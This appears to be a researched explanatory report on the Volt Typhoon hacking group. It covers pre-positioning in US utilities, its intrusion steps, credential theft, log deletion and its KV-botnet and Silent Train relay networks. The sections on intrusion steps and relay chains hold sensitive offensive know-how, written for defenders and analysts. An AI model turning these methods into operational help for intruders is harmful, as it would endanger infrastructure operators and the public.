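# Volt Typhoon and access to infrastructure held for a future crisis

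## What Volt Typhoon is and what pre-positioning means

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. Since at least 2021, the group has broken into the office networks of American power companies, water utilities, transport operators and telecommunications firms. Once inside, it usually does little except study the network and make sure it can return.

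The central claim about Volt Typhoon's purpose comes from a February 2024 joint advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The agencies assessed that the group wants its access for disruptive or destructive attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States". Officials call this pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a network so that it can be disrupted later.

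The agencies made this judgement with "high confidence", based on their own work inside victims' networks. They had confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater, on the American mainland and in outlying territories including Guam, which hosts a major US military presence in the Pacific. "Critical infrastructure" is the official term for services like these, on which a society depends. The US departments and agencies for energy, the environment and transport security joined the advisory, as did the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Canada's authority thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, but expected an American outage to affect Canada too because the two countries' systems are closely connected.

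### One water utility

Some of the victims are small. CISA and its partners describe organizations with limited cybersecurity that supply larger ones or important places. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, made a similar point about electricity in an interview with McDonnell for *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026). He said that small municipal utilities manage the grid around some key military installations, and that some of these utilities have "one person working on IT".

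A water utility runs two kinds of computer system. Its information technology (IT) network covers office systems such as staff accounts, email, file servers and billing. Its operational technology (OT) consists of the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. An intruder on the IT network can read documents and steal passwords, but needs access to the OT to interrupt the water supply directly. Engineers try to keep the two apart, but someone has to be able to log in to the plant's equipment, and the machines used for this often give an intruder a route from the IT network to the OT.

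CISA and its partners describe an intrusion at one such utility, which they do not name. The intruders obtained an administrator's username and password and signed in through the utility's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection staff use to work remotely. Over nine months they moved to a file server, to the domain controller (the server that checks users' passwords), and to two servers for managing other systems. One of these was adjacent to the OT, and the intruders looked through its saved connections in PuTTY, a common program for logging in to remote machines. These potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells, an electrical substation and the utility's network security devices. The agencies report no attempt to switch anything off.

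The intruders mostly worked without malware. They signed in with real credentials and used remote-access software and commands that Windows administrators use every day, a practice known as living off the land. Antivirus software has little to detect in such a session, and to someone reading the logs it looks like an administrator at work. A foothold is a working way back into the network, such as a stolen password that still opens the VPN. An intruder may have several, so closing one does not end the intrusion. Dwell time is how long an intruder has been inside before anyone notices. At the water utility it was at least nine months, the span of the movements investigators could reconstruct. In some other victims' networks, the agencies saw signs that the group had kept access and footholds for at least five years, and they advise anyone searching for the group to assume a long dwell time.

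After those nine months the intruders held passwords, documents and a list of routes to the equipment. Pre-positioned access consists largely of such things, and it need not include a hidden program at the pumps that can be triggered later. In most of the cases the agencies describe, the group was still on the IT side, but in one confirmed compromise it had moved into a control system and could reach a second.

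### Three purposes of an intrusion

States break into networks to collect secrets, to cause damage now, or to keep the ability to cause damage later. The same access can serve all three purposes, and a state may switch between them.

The most familiar reason for a state to break into a network is to collect secrets. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that in 2026 US authorities seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had been breaking into networks since 2018, including those of the Department of Energy, the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and NASA. A spy benefits from each useful document as soon as it is stolen. If the victim discovers the intrusion a year later, the spy loses access to future documents but keeps the ones already taken.

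An attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025 was meant to cause immediate damage, unlike pre-positioning, which holds access for later. Dragos, an American industrial cybersecurity company, blamed a group it calls Electrum, according to a news report that SoylentNews republished. Electrum overlaps with Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. An attacker who causes visible damage gives up their access, because the victim starts looking for the cause.

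Pre-positioning gives a state the option to attack later. It causes no immediate damage and yields no documents of much value in themselves. The state loses most of that option once the victim finds the intruder and closes every way back in. Staff also change their passwords and utilities replace their equipment, so the intruder has to return from time to time to check that the access still works. Fitzsimmons thought it likely that hackers were already inside the IT networks of American infrastructure and waiting "to hold it at risk for a time and place of their choosing". That judgement is hard to check because it concerns intrusions nobody has found yet.

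An intruder's first steps are much the same whatever the purpose. The intruder has to find a weakness in a device that faces the internet, usually a firewall or a VPN appliance. The next steps are to get an administrator's password, because ordinary accounts give little access, and to learn how the network is laid out, because outsiders do not know which server holds what. All of this has to be done without being detected. A spy needs the password to open the file server, a saboteur needs it to get near the control systems, and an intruder who plans to wait needs it to sign in again next year.

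QTFY and Volt Typhoon also target some of the same brands of equipment. QTFY exploited flaws in products from Fortinet, Pulse Secure, Citrix and Ivanti, among others. CISA and its partners list Fortinet, Citrix and Ivanti Connect Secure (the later name of Pulse Secure) among the products through which Volt Typhoon commonly enters. Both have also targeted utilities and telecommunications providers. A utility that finds a Chinese intruder in its firewall therefore knows little about the intruder's purpose.

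Stolen files do not always show whether an intruder is spying or preparing for sabotage. At one victim, Volt Typhoon collected diagrams and documentation for control systems, relays and switchgear, and probably copied them out. These documents could help an engineer at a rival manufacturer or a planner deciding which breakers to open. The agencies interpreted the theft as preparation for sabotage because of what the group did over months and years: which machines it approached, what it left alone, and how often it returned for new passwords. Little of this behavior is visible in the first week of an intrusion.

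Microsoft's first account of the group left open whether it was only spying or also preparing for disruption. Microsoft (2023) described an actor that "typically focuses on espionage and information gathering" and thought that it intended to spy and remain undetected for as long as possible. The company had only "moderate confidence" that the campaign was developing the means to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Less than nine months later, the American agencies wrote that the group's targets and behaviour did not fit traditional espionage. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports officials' view that the targets are good for gathering intelligence and that an adversary could also use them to shut off power or block access to ports.

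### Timeline

The public record runs well behind the intrusions themselves, by years in some cases.

- Early 2019 or before: the group gains access to some of its victims. This date follows from the advisory of February 2024, in which the agencies reported signs of footholds at least five years old.
- Mid-2021: the start of the group's activity as Microsoft dates it. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see all of what the group did, so an earlier start does not contradict its account.
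- 24 May 2023: Microsoft names Volt Typhoon publicly and describes victims in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. On the same day the cybersecurity authorities of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issue their first joint advisory on the group, which Lostri (2023) summarized for the website Lawfare.
- December 2023 to January 2024: the FBI removes the group's malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers, through which the group had been passing its traffic to hide where it came from. The bureau announces the operation on 31 January, as The Conversation's *What is Volt Typhoon?* recounts.
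- 7 February 2024: CISA, the NSA and the FBI publish the advisory with the claim about a crisis or conflict.
- 2025: according to Dragos, the group continues to break into American electricity, oil and gas companies.
- 28 October 2026: the research team of the telecommunications company Lumen publishes Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026), on a second relay network that the group had begun to build before the FBI dismantled the first.

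Nobody has published a full count of victims. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group reached hundreds of critical infrastructure networks through its second relay network. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports only that Lumen's monitoring led to hundreds of notifications to victims over three years. The organizations involved included defence contractors, IT firms and universities with military ties as well as water, energy and transport operators, so that figure is not a count of utilities. It also leaves out any intrusion that Lumen could not tie to this relay network. Unnamed sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, that Energy Department facilities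 and utilities were also affected. If they are right, the campaign was still reaching the energy sector long after the warnings of 2023 and 2024.

### The group's names and its place in the Chinese state

Security companies each name the activity they observe, so one group can have several names. CISA and its partners treat Vanguard Panda, Bronze Silhouette, Insidious Taurus, Dev-0391, UNC3236 and Voltzite as other names for Volt Typhoon. These names do not always match exactly, because each refers to a cluster of intrusions with similar methods, servers and victims, and companies with different customers can group the intrusions differently. Dragos uses the name Voltzite, and its chief executive, Robert M. Lee, calls Voltzite "highly correlated" with Volt Typhoon, which is more cautious than calling them the same. Dragos also tracks a separate group, Sylvanite, that breaks in first and then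 hands the access to Voltzite, so "Volt Typhoon" may cover several teams that divide the work.

Shared equipment is not enough to identify a group. The routers that the FBI cleaned in the winter of 2023–24 had carried traffic for various Chinese state-sponsored groups, including Volt Typhoon, as Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* explains. In October 2026, Cisco's researchers described a group, UAT-11473, whose infrastructure "overlaps considerably" with Volt Typhoon's newer relay network, but they kept a separate name for the group.

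The firmest part of the attribution is that the group works for the Chinese state. Five governments and Microsoft have said so, though their judgments are not fully independent, since companies such as Lumen share what they learn with US agencies. The February 2024 advisory describes at length how the group operates but does not present the evidence linking it to Beijing, so readers have to trust the agencies on that point. China rejects the attribution and, after another allied warning in March 2024, again denied engaging in offensive cyberespionage, The Conversation reports.

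It is much less certain which part of the Chinese state is behind Volt Typhoon. CISA and its partners write "PRC state-sponsored" and name no ministry, military unit, company or individual. In the QTFY case, by contrast, the Justice Department unsealed an affidavit and officials identified a front company in Nanjing. Press reports place Volt Typhoon in the People's Liberation Army. One of them, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026), is a Greek account of Financial Times reporting. It links Volt Typhoon and a group called Flax Typhoon to the army, and a third group, Violet Typhoon, to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. It gives no evidence for placing Volt Typhoon in the army. A well-documented link would help show the group's purpose, because an army has more use for wartime sabotage than a civilian intelligence service does, but this one is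 too thin to count for much.

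## How the intruders get in and stay for years

In the intrusions they investigated, CISA and its partners saw Volt Typhoon follow eight steps in a regular order, with variations to suit each victim. They could only study intrusions that had been discovered, so this pattern may leave out methods that are harder to detect.

### From the internet to an administrator's password

The intruders first read the organization's website and search the web to learn how its network fits together, what protects it and who runs it. According to industry reports that the agencies cite, the intruders also use Shodan, Censys and FOFA, search engines for devices connected to the internet. From this they learn which device to attack, whose password would be most useful and when staff normally work. The victim sees almost nothing of this, because most of the searching takes place on other companies' servers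 and a visit to its own website looks like any other.

The group gets in by exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing appliance, such as a router, firewall or VPN gateway. It often uses attack code that others have published for known flaws, but it can also find and use zero-days, which are flaws the maker cannot yet fix. In one case it probably got in through an unpatched Fortinet firewall, and investigators found signs of the attack in the crash logs of the firewall's VPN software. After the break-in, the intruders usually connect through the VPN as a remote employee would, so their traffic mixes with everyone else's. The login is recorded, but it looks odd only if, for example, the same employee seems to have signed in from two distant places within a short time.

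The third step is to obtain an administrator's credentials. The group often does this by exploiting another flaw, in the operating system or a network service, that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers. Sometimes the credentials are already on the appliance. At one victim, where the intruders had probably used the same Fortinet flaw, someone had stored a domain administrator's password insecurely on the unpatched device. A domain administrator has authority over the accounts and computers of the whole Windows network, so the password gave the intruders almost all the access they needed.

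Reading a stored password leaves little trace, but other methods are easier to detect. In one confirmed case, the intruders ran Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that most antivirus products recognize.

### The account database

The intruders use an administrator's credentials to move to the domain controller, usually through Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Windows logs when each remote session starts and ends, which account was used, and the address it came from. A real administrator's sessions produce the same entries, so the log helps only a reader who knows, for example, that the administrator was on vacation that week or never connects from that machine.

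The fifth step is to look around, which security specialists call discovery. Windows includes tools that list users, network connections and the programs that are running, and the agencies name twenty such tools that the group has used. The intruders also search the victim's login records for particular people and periods. On one domain controller, the command history showed that they had copied the records of successful logins into a file, from which they could work out who signs in and when. They had made a second file and deleted it, but investigators found its name in the disk's index. Another file on a domain controller contained a user's keystrokes and the titles of their open windows, each with a time.

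The intruders seem to do this work by hand. Industry reports that the agencies cite describe operators adjusting some commands and repeating them several times, as if experimenting.

Whether the intruders leave a trace as they explore a network depends on settings that many organizations never change. CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, the joint advisory of May 2023, warned that Windows does not by default trace the commands that pass through one of its main management tools, so there may be no record of the command or the user. Fewer than 5 percent of the industrial environments that Dragos assessed kept the records of PowerShell, Windows' scripting tool, that defenders need to detect Voltzite's methods, according to CSO Online's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks* (2026).

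In the sixth step, the intruders steal the account database, a file on the domain controller that contains the user name, group memberships and hashed password of every account in the domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that nobody can simply reverse. Windows locks the file while the server is running, so ordinary copying fails. The intruders instead use a Windows backup function to make a snapshot, which preserves the whole disk as it was at one moment. They copy the database from the snapshot, where it is not locked, along with the system settings that hold the key to its encryption.

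Sophos' *Chinese Cyberespionage Group BRONZE SILHOUETTE Targets US Government and Defense Organizations* describes one such theft, which incident responders from the security company Secureworks investigated. The intruders packed the database and the settings into an archive with 7-Zip, a common compression program, probably to send them out. A few days later they moved to another server and kept looking around.

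Of the eight steps, this one leaves some of the most useful evidence. Windows writes an entry in its application log when someone creates or opens a copy of the account database in an unusual place. These entries stay on the machine longer than those in the security log, which matters when the theft happened years ago. Backup software also makes copies, so a defender still has to find out who made this one.

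The group then cracks the passwords, probably on its own computers. A cracking program hashes a guess and checks whether the result matches the stolen hash. It may try every combination of characters, work through a list of likely words or look up the hash in tables calculated beforehand. Guessing at a login page is slow and can lock the account after a few failures, but a thief with a copy of the hashes can make unlimited guesses. The victim can't detect this, so the agencies can say only that the group "likely" does it.

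Intruders can crack weak passwords quickly but may never crack long ones. Even a strong password protects less than it seems to, because some Windows logins can succeed with only the password's hash. The agencies think the group may be able to use this method. They tell victims to assume the intruders control the whole domain.

### The search for the equipment

Only the eighth step concerns operational technology (OT). The intruders have tried to log in to control equipment with the manufacturers' default passwords, which buyers are supposed to change. In some cases they already had working credentials, because the stolen database included accounts for the OT systems. That happens when an organization manages its plant and office computers through the same domain. Sharing a domain saves the staff work, but it also means that credentials stolen from an office server can give access to the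 plant. Few people in an office have any reason to connect to a pump controller, so such logins should stand out in the records of traffic between the two networks, if the organization has kept them.

Intruders can also get in without going through the domain controller. Dragos (2026) reports that Voltzite reached American pipeline operations through cellular gateways, the devices that connect remote equipment to the mobile phone network, and then moved to engineers' workstations. A utility could watch its domain controller closely and still miss an intruder who came in this way.

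### Access as upkeep

Because passwords and equipment change, an intruder who wants to be able to return in three years has to keep the access in repair.

According to CISA and its partners, the intruders do little besides discovery for a long time after they obtain working accounts. The group then returns to the same organizations over several years to test its access and steal fresh credentials. At one victim it probably took the account database from three domain controllers in a four-year period, and at another it took the database twice in nine months. A private company working with the agencies saw the group collect passwords at regular intervals in one confirmed compromise.

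The agencies do not give the dates of the thefts in the four-year case. Domain controllers in the same domain hold copies of the same database, so the intruders would gain little by stealing it from three of them on one day. Either the thefts took place at different times, which fits the idea that the intruders were renewing what they had stolen, or the three machines served different parts of the organization. The nine-month case is clearer evidence of renewal, because the intruders went back to the same victim for something they already had.

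Volt Typhoon uses valid accounts where most intruders use malware. A password works until somebody changes it and, unlike a hidden program, does not have to survive updates, avoid antivirus software or contact its operator from time to time. Joint guidance for executives on the website of IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, states that Volt Typhoon does not rely on malware to maintain access.

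The evidence on how much the group relies on malware is mixed. In one case the agencies found that the group had installed a tunneling program, which keeps a channel open from inside the network to the attackers' servers. One copy was on a telephone contact center's server and another on a second server, both under names that could pass for ordinary software. Dragos gives malware a larger role. Lee (2026), in *Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report Year in Review Executive Briefing*, lists web shells on internet-facing appliances as Voltzite's means of keeping access. A web shell is a small program on a server that accepts an attacker's commands over the web. Lee also told reporters that Voltzite had embedded malware in American utilities "to maintain long-term persistence", according to SoylentNews.

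Both descriptions can be right. The intruders can keep a web shell on an appliance at the network's edge, where few owners can run antivirus software, and use stolen accounts to move around inside. The group may also have changed its methods after the agencies published the old ones in 2024, or Voltzite and Volt Typhoon may not be exactly the same people. The difference matters to victims because changing every password does not remove a web shell.

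The intruders maintain their access partly by watching the people who run the network. At one victim, they connected to a network administrator's workstation and tried to copy the Chrome browsing history. The first attempt failed, but they then opened a compressed file that presumably contained the same data. About four months later, they went back for the passwords saved in the browser and the key that decrypts them. The group has also targeted the personal email of key IT staff after breaking in. The agencies link this interest to network changes that might affect the group's access. The intruders could learn from an administrator's email, for example, that the company is about to replace its VPN.

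Stolen credentials may also give the group access to systems outside the victim's own network. While the group was inside one organization's network, someone tried to log in to the organization's Microsoft cloud account, possibly with passwords from the stolen database. The failed logins came from addresses with no known connection to Volt Typhoon, and investigators could not establish who was responsible.

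### Deleted logs and office hours

The group hides its activity by deleting selected logs and the temporary files it has used. But the deletion can also expose the group, because Windows records when someone clears its security log. Administrators seldom have reason to clear it, and the agencies recommend investigating every such entry.

Missing logs also make it hard to date an intrusion. Computers routinely overwrite old records, and an intruder who deletes a few more can leave investigators with a handful of entries from different years. Investigators then date the break-in from the oldest sign they can find, so the five years that the agencies report for some victims is a minimum.

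The evidence that the group limits its logins to its victims' working hours is weaker. The agencies say that in some instances the intruders "may have abstained" from using stolen accounts outside those hours, when a login could set off an alert. They infer this from an absence of logins. But if the operators work in China, the working day on the American mainland falls mostly during their night, and they would be unlikely to keep to it by accident. An alert for logins at three in the morning is a simple and common defense, and an intruder who has studied the staff's routine can easily avoid it.

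### One group breaks in and another stays

Breaking into a firewall and understanding a power station require different skills. In February 2026 Dragos described two groups that divide this work, with Sylvanite breaking in and Voltzite staying inside. Dragos chief executive Robert Lee told reporters that Sylvanite is "the team working with or for Voltzite" that develops the access, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

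According to Dragos' profile *SYLVANITE*, the group of that name has been active since 2023. It has targeted electricity, water, oil and gas, and manufacturing companies in places including North America, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Guam, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia. It follows security research closely and turns newly disclosed flaws into working attacks. Once inside, it steals credentials and installs web shells that run in the compromised appliance's memory, so a disk search won't find them. It does not try to disrupt OT itself.

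Sylvanite is useful to Voltzite because it works quickly. According to Lee's briefing, it exploited flaws in Ivanti's VPN products within 48 hours of their disclosure. Attackers can often work out how to exploit a flaw from the company's announcement or the repaired software. The appliance's owner, meanwhile, has to learn of the flaw, obtain the fix, test it and interrupt the VPN that employees and contractors depend on to install it. A small utility may not manage that in two days. The 48-hour figure applies only to Ivanti's products, and Lee's slides do not give it as an average for everything Sylvanite attacks.

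Dragos says that Sylvanite broke into several targets through flaws that software makers had not yet patched, so even installing patches immediately would not have kept it out. CSO Online counts two such flaws in the spring of 2025, one in business software from SAP and one in Ivanti's Endpoint Manager Mobile, which companies use to manage employees' phones.

Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes how attackers entered an American utility through the Ivanti product in May 2025. They copied user details and Office 365 tokens from the product's database, then used these to move through the internal network. A token proves that a user has already logged in, so whoever holds it may not need the password. The neighboring networks had kept too few records for the responders to tell whether the attackers had approached the OT. A utility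 in this position cannot rule out that someone still has a route to its equipment.

Dragos encountered Sylvanite while responding to incidents at American electric and water utilities, and says it directly observed the group handing over access to Voltzite. Tonkin (2026), Dragos' technology chief for electricity, says in the briefing *2026 Electric OT Threat Trends and Defensive Priorities* that the handover took days at one electric utility. He also says that such pairs of groups have cut the time between a break-in and an intrusion capable of reaching operational technology (OT) from weeks to days. If that is right, a utility that finds and closes the first break-in after a month may remove Sylvanite but leave Voltzite, which could by then have its own passwords.

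It is harder to tell how separate the two groups are. Dragos lists UNC3236 among the names that overlap with Sylvanite, while CISA and its partners listed it as another name for Volt Typhoon. Some of the activity the agencies attributed to Volt Typhoon in 2024 may therefore have been Sylvanite's, and the eight steps they described may be those of two teams working in turn. Dragos publishes few technical details about the groups it follows because, it says, they would help other attackers, so outsiders cannot check how it distinguished the two.

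Lee thinks the two teams are either a government team working with a contractor or laboratory, or two separate agencies, CSO Online reports. Either would point to a well-funded state operation, but neither explanation identifies the organizations. Dragos describes a similar Russian arrangement, in which a group it calls Kamacite gains access for Electrum, which it blames for the attack on Poland's grid.

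### What it costs to keep access

Maintaining this access takes staff time. The agencies say that the group keeps devoting resources to a network after breaking in, and adapts its methods to each one. Somebody has to learn which servers matter at a particular utility, test the accounts and replace any that stop working. If the group has reached hundreds of networks, as Kapko reports, it must either employ many operators or neglect some of its victims. The division of labor helps, because the people who attack firewalls do not need to understand how a utility's pumps work.

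Each return visit also gives the victim another chance to discover the intruder. Suppose an intruder visits four times a year and the victim has a 5 percent chance of noticing each visit. If the chances are independent, the probability of remaining unnoticed for five years is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If the chance of noticing each visit is only 0.5 percent, that probability rises to about 90 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but differences in the chance of detection explain why the same group can last for years at one company and be caught within months at another. Those differences depend mostly on whether the victim keeps logs and reads them. Visits to renew access are among the riskier ones, since copying the account database produces the log entries that investigators look for first.

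An intruder can reduce this risk by visiting less often, but the passwords then get older, and it is more likely that none will work when the intruder needs one.

Once all its stolen accounts have stopped working, the group needs another flaw in an internet-facing device. It therefore depends on victims who patch late or keep equipment that the maker no longer supports. A zero-day removes that dependence for a while, but each use risks exposing the flaw. The maker can then patch it for all customers, and the group may lose that way into dozens of organizations within a few weeks. Passwords stolen and web shells installed before the patch still work after it, so the group has good reason to do both early.

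Many owners will not apply the repair quickly, and some have none to apply. Dragos found that 26 percent of the security advisories on industrial products it reviewed for 2025 offered no patch or other remedy from the maker. Lee expects that some compromised sites will never be cleaned up. He has a commercial interest in the warning, because his company sells the monitoring he says these sites lack. But his expectation is consistent with the May 2025 case, in which responders could not determine how far the intruders had gone. Such sites also take the group the least effort to keep, because an old password will probably keep working where nobody checks who is using it.

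## The relay networks that hide where the intruders come from

A stolen password that still works on a utility's VPN is much less useful if the login comes from an address in China. An organization can refuse connections from countries where it has no staff (geo-blocking) and block addresses used in earlier attacks. Even without these filters, a foreign address in the VPN's records is one of the few things that could distinguish the intruder from the employee whose password they are using.

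Intruders hide where they are by sending their traffic through other people's devices. The machine at the far end receives the address of the device that forwarded the connection instead of the intruder's. If that device is a hacked router in a house near the utility, the login looks like it comes from an employee working from home. The router keeps working, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything.

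Relays also slow down investigators. The victim's records contain only the last address in the chain. To trace the connection further, investigators have to examine that router, find the address it was communicating with, and then repeat this with the next device, which may be in another country. Home routers keep few records, and many lose them when they restart.

In April 2026, CISA and partner organizations in countries including the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan warned that Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and other Chinese groups work through networks of hacked home and small-office devices. The agencies described this method as "low-cost, low-risk, deniable", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). One such network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide by the FBI's count. The Washington Times (2026)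 reports that these included routers, web cameras, video recorders and network storage devices.

### The KV-botnet

A botnet is a set of hacked devices that one operator controls. Volt Typhoon used one that Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research team, named the KV-botnet and traced back to February 2022. Of its two main clusters, the JDY cluster scanned the internet for possible targets, and the KV cluster carried hidden traffic to the more valuable ones. Separating the two jobs makes sense because addresses used for scanning attract attention and are likely to end up on blocklists.

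JDY consisted entirely of two models of Cisco router and averaged about 800 devices a month. The KV cluster usually had around 100 devices. It consisted of Cisco and DrayTek routers and Netgear ProSAFE firewalls, mostly models that their makers no longer supported, and the operators added Axis security cameras in November 2023.

Black Lotus Labs could not determine how the operators first broke into the KV devices, but it worked out most of what happened next. A script stopped security programs on the device and deleted other hackers' malware. The operators' program then loaded into memory, erased its files from the disk and took the name of a program already on the device. It opened a random port, a numbered channel for connections, and changed the device's firewall rules to let traffic through. The operators could then link several devices into a chain. Because the program existed only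 in memory, restarting the router removed it, and the operators had to break in again.

The operators seem to have done much of this by hand. The server that delivered the malware accepted connections for only about an hour at a time, at irregular intervals. The operators managed the botnet from addresses in China and during Chinese working hours. This is consistent with the agencies' suggestion that Volt Typhoon avoided logging in outside its victims' working hours, since one team could infect routers during the day in China and another could sign in to American networks overnight.

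The evidence that Volt Typhoon used the botnet comes from traffic records. In July 2022, a ProSAFE firewall stayed connected to an internet provider's address in Guam for several days and transferred a large amount of data. That autumn, nine devices relayed traffic for three organizations in Guam, and four of the nine were also in contact with a server that delivered the botnet's malware. The operators stopped work around 24 May 2023, when Microsoft and five governments exposed Volt Typhoon, and began a new wave of infections in August. The pause is weaker evidence than the Guam traffic, because any group using the same kind of routers had reason to be careful that summer. Black Lotus Labs concluded that Volt Typhoon was "at least one user" of the botnet.

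### What the takedown removed

A judge signed the first warrant against the KV-botnet on 6 December 2023. Black Lotus Labs infers from that date and the traffic it saw that, within two days, the FBI began sending the infected routers commands that deleted the malware and made reinfection harder.

The operators noticed almost at once. On Friday 8 December they worked for eight hours without a break, until about eleven at night in Beijing, and on Saturday they worked for ten more. By Monday they had contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all ProSAFE firewalls visible on the internet. Most of these attempts seem not to have produced a lasting connection, since only 630 of the devices, about 21 percent, communicated with the operators' server on more than one day that month.

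The operators also had backup control servers, which had started running the day before the judge signed the warrant. Lumen responded by null-routing the control servers it found, meaning its own network discarded all traffic to them. Operators cannot use an infected router that cannot reach its control server. Lumen blocked the last of the KV cluster's known servers on 8 January 2024 and saw no new ones that month, so it judged this part of the botnet inactive.

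The JDY cluster was still working in mid-January, but it had shrunk from around 1,500 devices to around 650. It had also gone quiet for about 15 days, probably because the operators were busy trying to save the KV cluster. Black Lotus Labs suspects that the FBI had concentrated on the KV cluster. By October 2026 Black Lotus Labs was pointing readers to a further report on an expanded JDY botnet, which now included internet-connected devices other than routers and helped attackers exploit flaws quickly.

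The takedown is usually described as cleaning hundreds of routers, but Black Lotus Labs wrote of thousands in 2026. The KV cluster rarely had more than a few hundred devices in any month, so the larger figure probably includes JDY or counts every device infected over the botnet's life.

The FBI cleaned the routers but not the utilities' networks, so the group's stolen passwords still worked. The group needed only another way to connect without revealing its location, and it had already begun to build one.

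### Silent Train

Black Lotus Labs first saw consistent activity on the second relay network, which it calls Silent Train, in November 2023. The operators break into a few devices when they need them, use them for one session and then abandon them, whereas the KV-botnet kept a pool of infected devices ready for use.

The operators start a session from a rented server outside the United States. They break into a router abroad through an administration page that its owner has left open to the internet, then start a temporary service on it for SSH, a standard remote login tool that can also forward traffic. From that router they connect to another device, and eventually to one in the United States, which contacts the victim. According to Help Net Security, there were up to six hops between the operators and their target. At the end they restore the router by deleting the SSH service, its keys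 and its settings.

Sessions lasted about four hours on average, though some lasted only a few minutes. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told Kapko that the group could build a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes. Nobody could find and test several vulnerable routers in that time, so the operators presumably keep a list of devices they know they can enter. Horka compared the system to "an organized inventory of capabilities".

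The inventory covers more than 27 classes of device, each with a fixed role. Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* reports that modems made by the Brazilian company Intelbras served only as relays, while Netgear Orbi routers and FortiGate firewalls were the American exit points. The operators scouted from other infrastructure and used Silent Train only for break-ins, stealing passwords and data, and returning to networks they had already entered. A typical session targeted one to five victims.

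These fixed roles helped Lumen follow the group. The company carries a large amount of internet traffic, so its researchers could look for the same kinds of devices connecting in the same order, even when every address had changed. Horka told McLaughlin that the search often felt like "a wild goose chase" before his team found a pattern it could reproduce.

A second takedown like the first would be difficult. In December 2023 the FBI had a set of infected routers to clean, and Lumen had control servers to block. Most of the routers on any list of Silent Train's devices would be clean within hours. Horka told Kapko that "there isn't one network to take down" and that stopping the group from rebuilding is a much harder problem than removing individual pieces. His account is closer to the evidence than Clubic's and does not support Clubic's claim that the network was eventually neutralized.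 Lumen says it quietly disrupted some of the activity while tracking it.

In early 2025, the operators began to keep some hacked business equipment for one to three months, Clubic reports, while they continued to discard home routers after each session. TecnoAndroid's *Volt Typhoon usa Silent Train per nascondere attacchi zero day* describes the result as a hybrid system. The operators also introduced reverse tunnels, in which the hacked device connects out to their server, so it does not need an open port that a defender scanning the internet might find.

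Neither outlet gives a reason for keeping the business equipment longer. It may be harder to break into than a home router, which would make it wasteful to abandon after four hours, and traffic from a company's firewall may look more trustworthy to the victim. But if a device stays hacked for three months, its owner has more time to notice, and investigators have something to examine.

Lumen's tracking led to hundreds of victim notifications, but there were probably more victims. Horka warned that his team's observations are not "a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity", because the chains disappear so quickly, and Lumen cannot see traffic that never crosses its network. The notifications do not show how far the intruders got in each case. The most frequent targets were in Hawaii, California and Texas, a pattern Lumen connects with a possible crisis in the Indo-Pacific.

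### Attacks on control planes

The group used Silent Train to attack control planes, the management systems from which an organization or its supplier directs many devices at once. For example, a company with fifty offices may configure the routers in all of them from one console.

Breaking into a control-plane system spares an intruder most of the slow work of getting from the firewall to the domain controller. The system already has authority over the devices it manages, usually holds a list of them, and has built-in functions for sending them commands and files. The intruder can use those functions directly, and the devices receive the commands from the same system as usual. Help Net Security reports that investigators found intruders using these functions for remote control and file transfer, along with web shells that ran only in memory. In several cases the intruders had also erased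 or altered logs.

Intruders gain more when the system they break into belongs to a managed service provider, a company that runs other companies' computers. One break-in can then give them access to the networks of all its customers, including small utilities that have no IT department.

Black Lotus Labs connects Volt Typhoon with four confirmed zero-day campaigns and one likely one, all against systems of this kind:

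- Versa Director, with which internet and service providers manage their customers' networks. The intruders installed a program that stole administrators' passwords. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported four victims in the United States and one elsewhere, with the first known attack on 12 June 2024.
- N-able N-central, a console for monitoring and managing computers remotely. This campaign used two separate flaws.
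- Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN, which directs the traffic between an organization's sites.
- VeloCloud Orchestrator, a product of the American company Arista that does a similar job.
- Quest KACE, which manages an organization's computers. This is the unconfirmed case. Clubic reports more than thirty victims before the maker repaired the flaw in October 2025.

The flaws are confirmed as zero-days, but their links to Volt Typhoon are not all equally certain. When Black Lotus Labs published the Versa campaign in 2024, it had only "medium" confidence that Volt Typhoon was responsible, based on similar methods such as backdoors that ran only in memory and attacks on companies that supply IT infrastructure. In their 2026 account, the researchers attribute the campaign to Volt Typhoon without that reservation.

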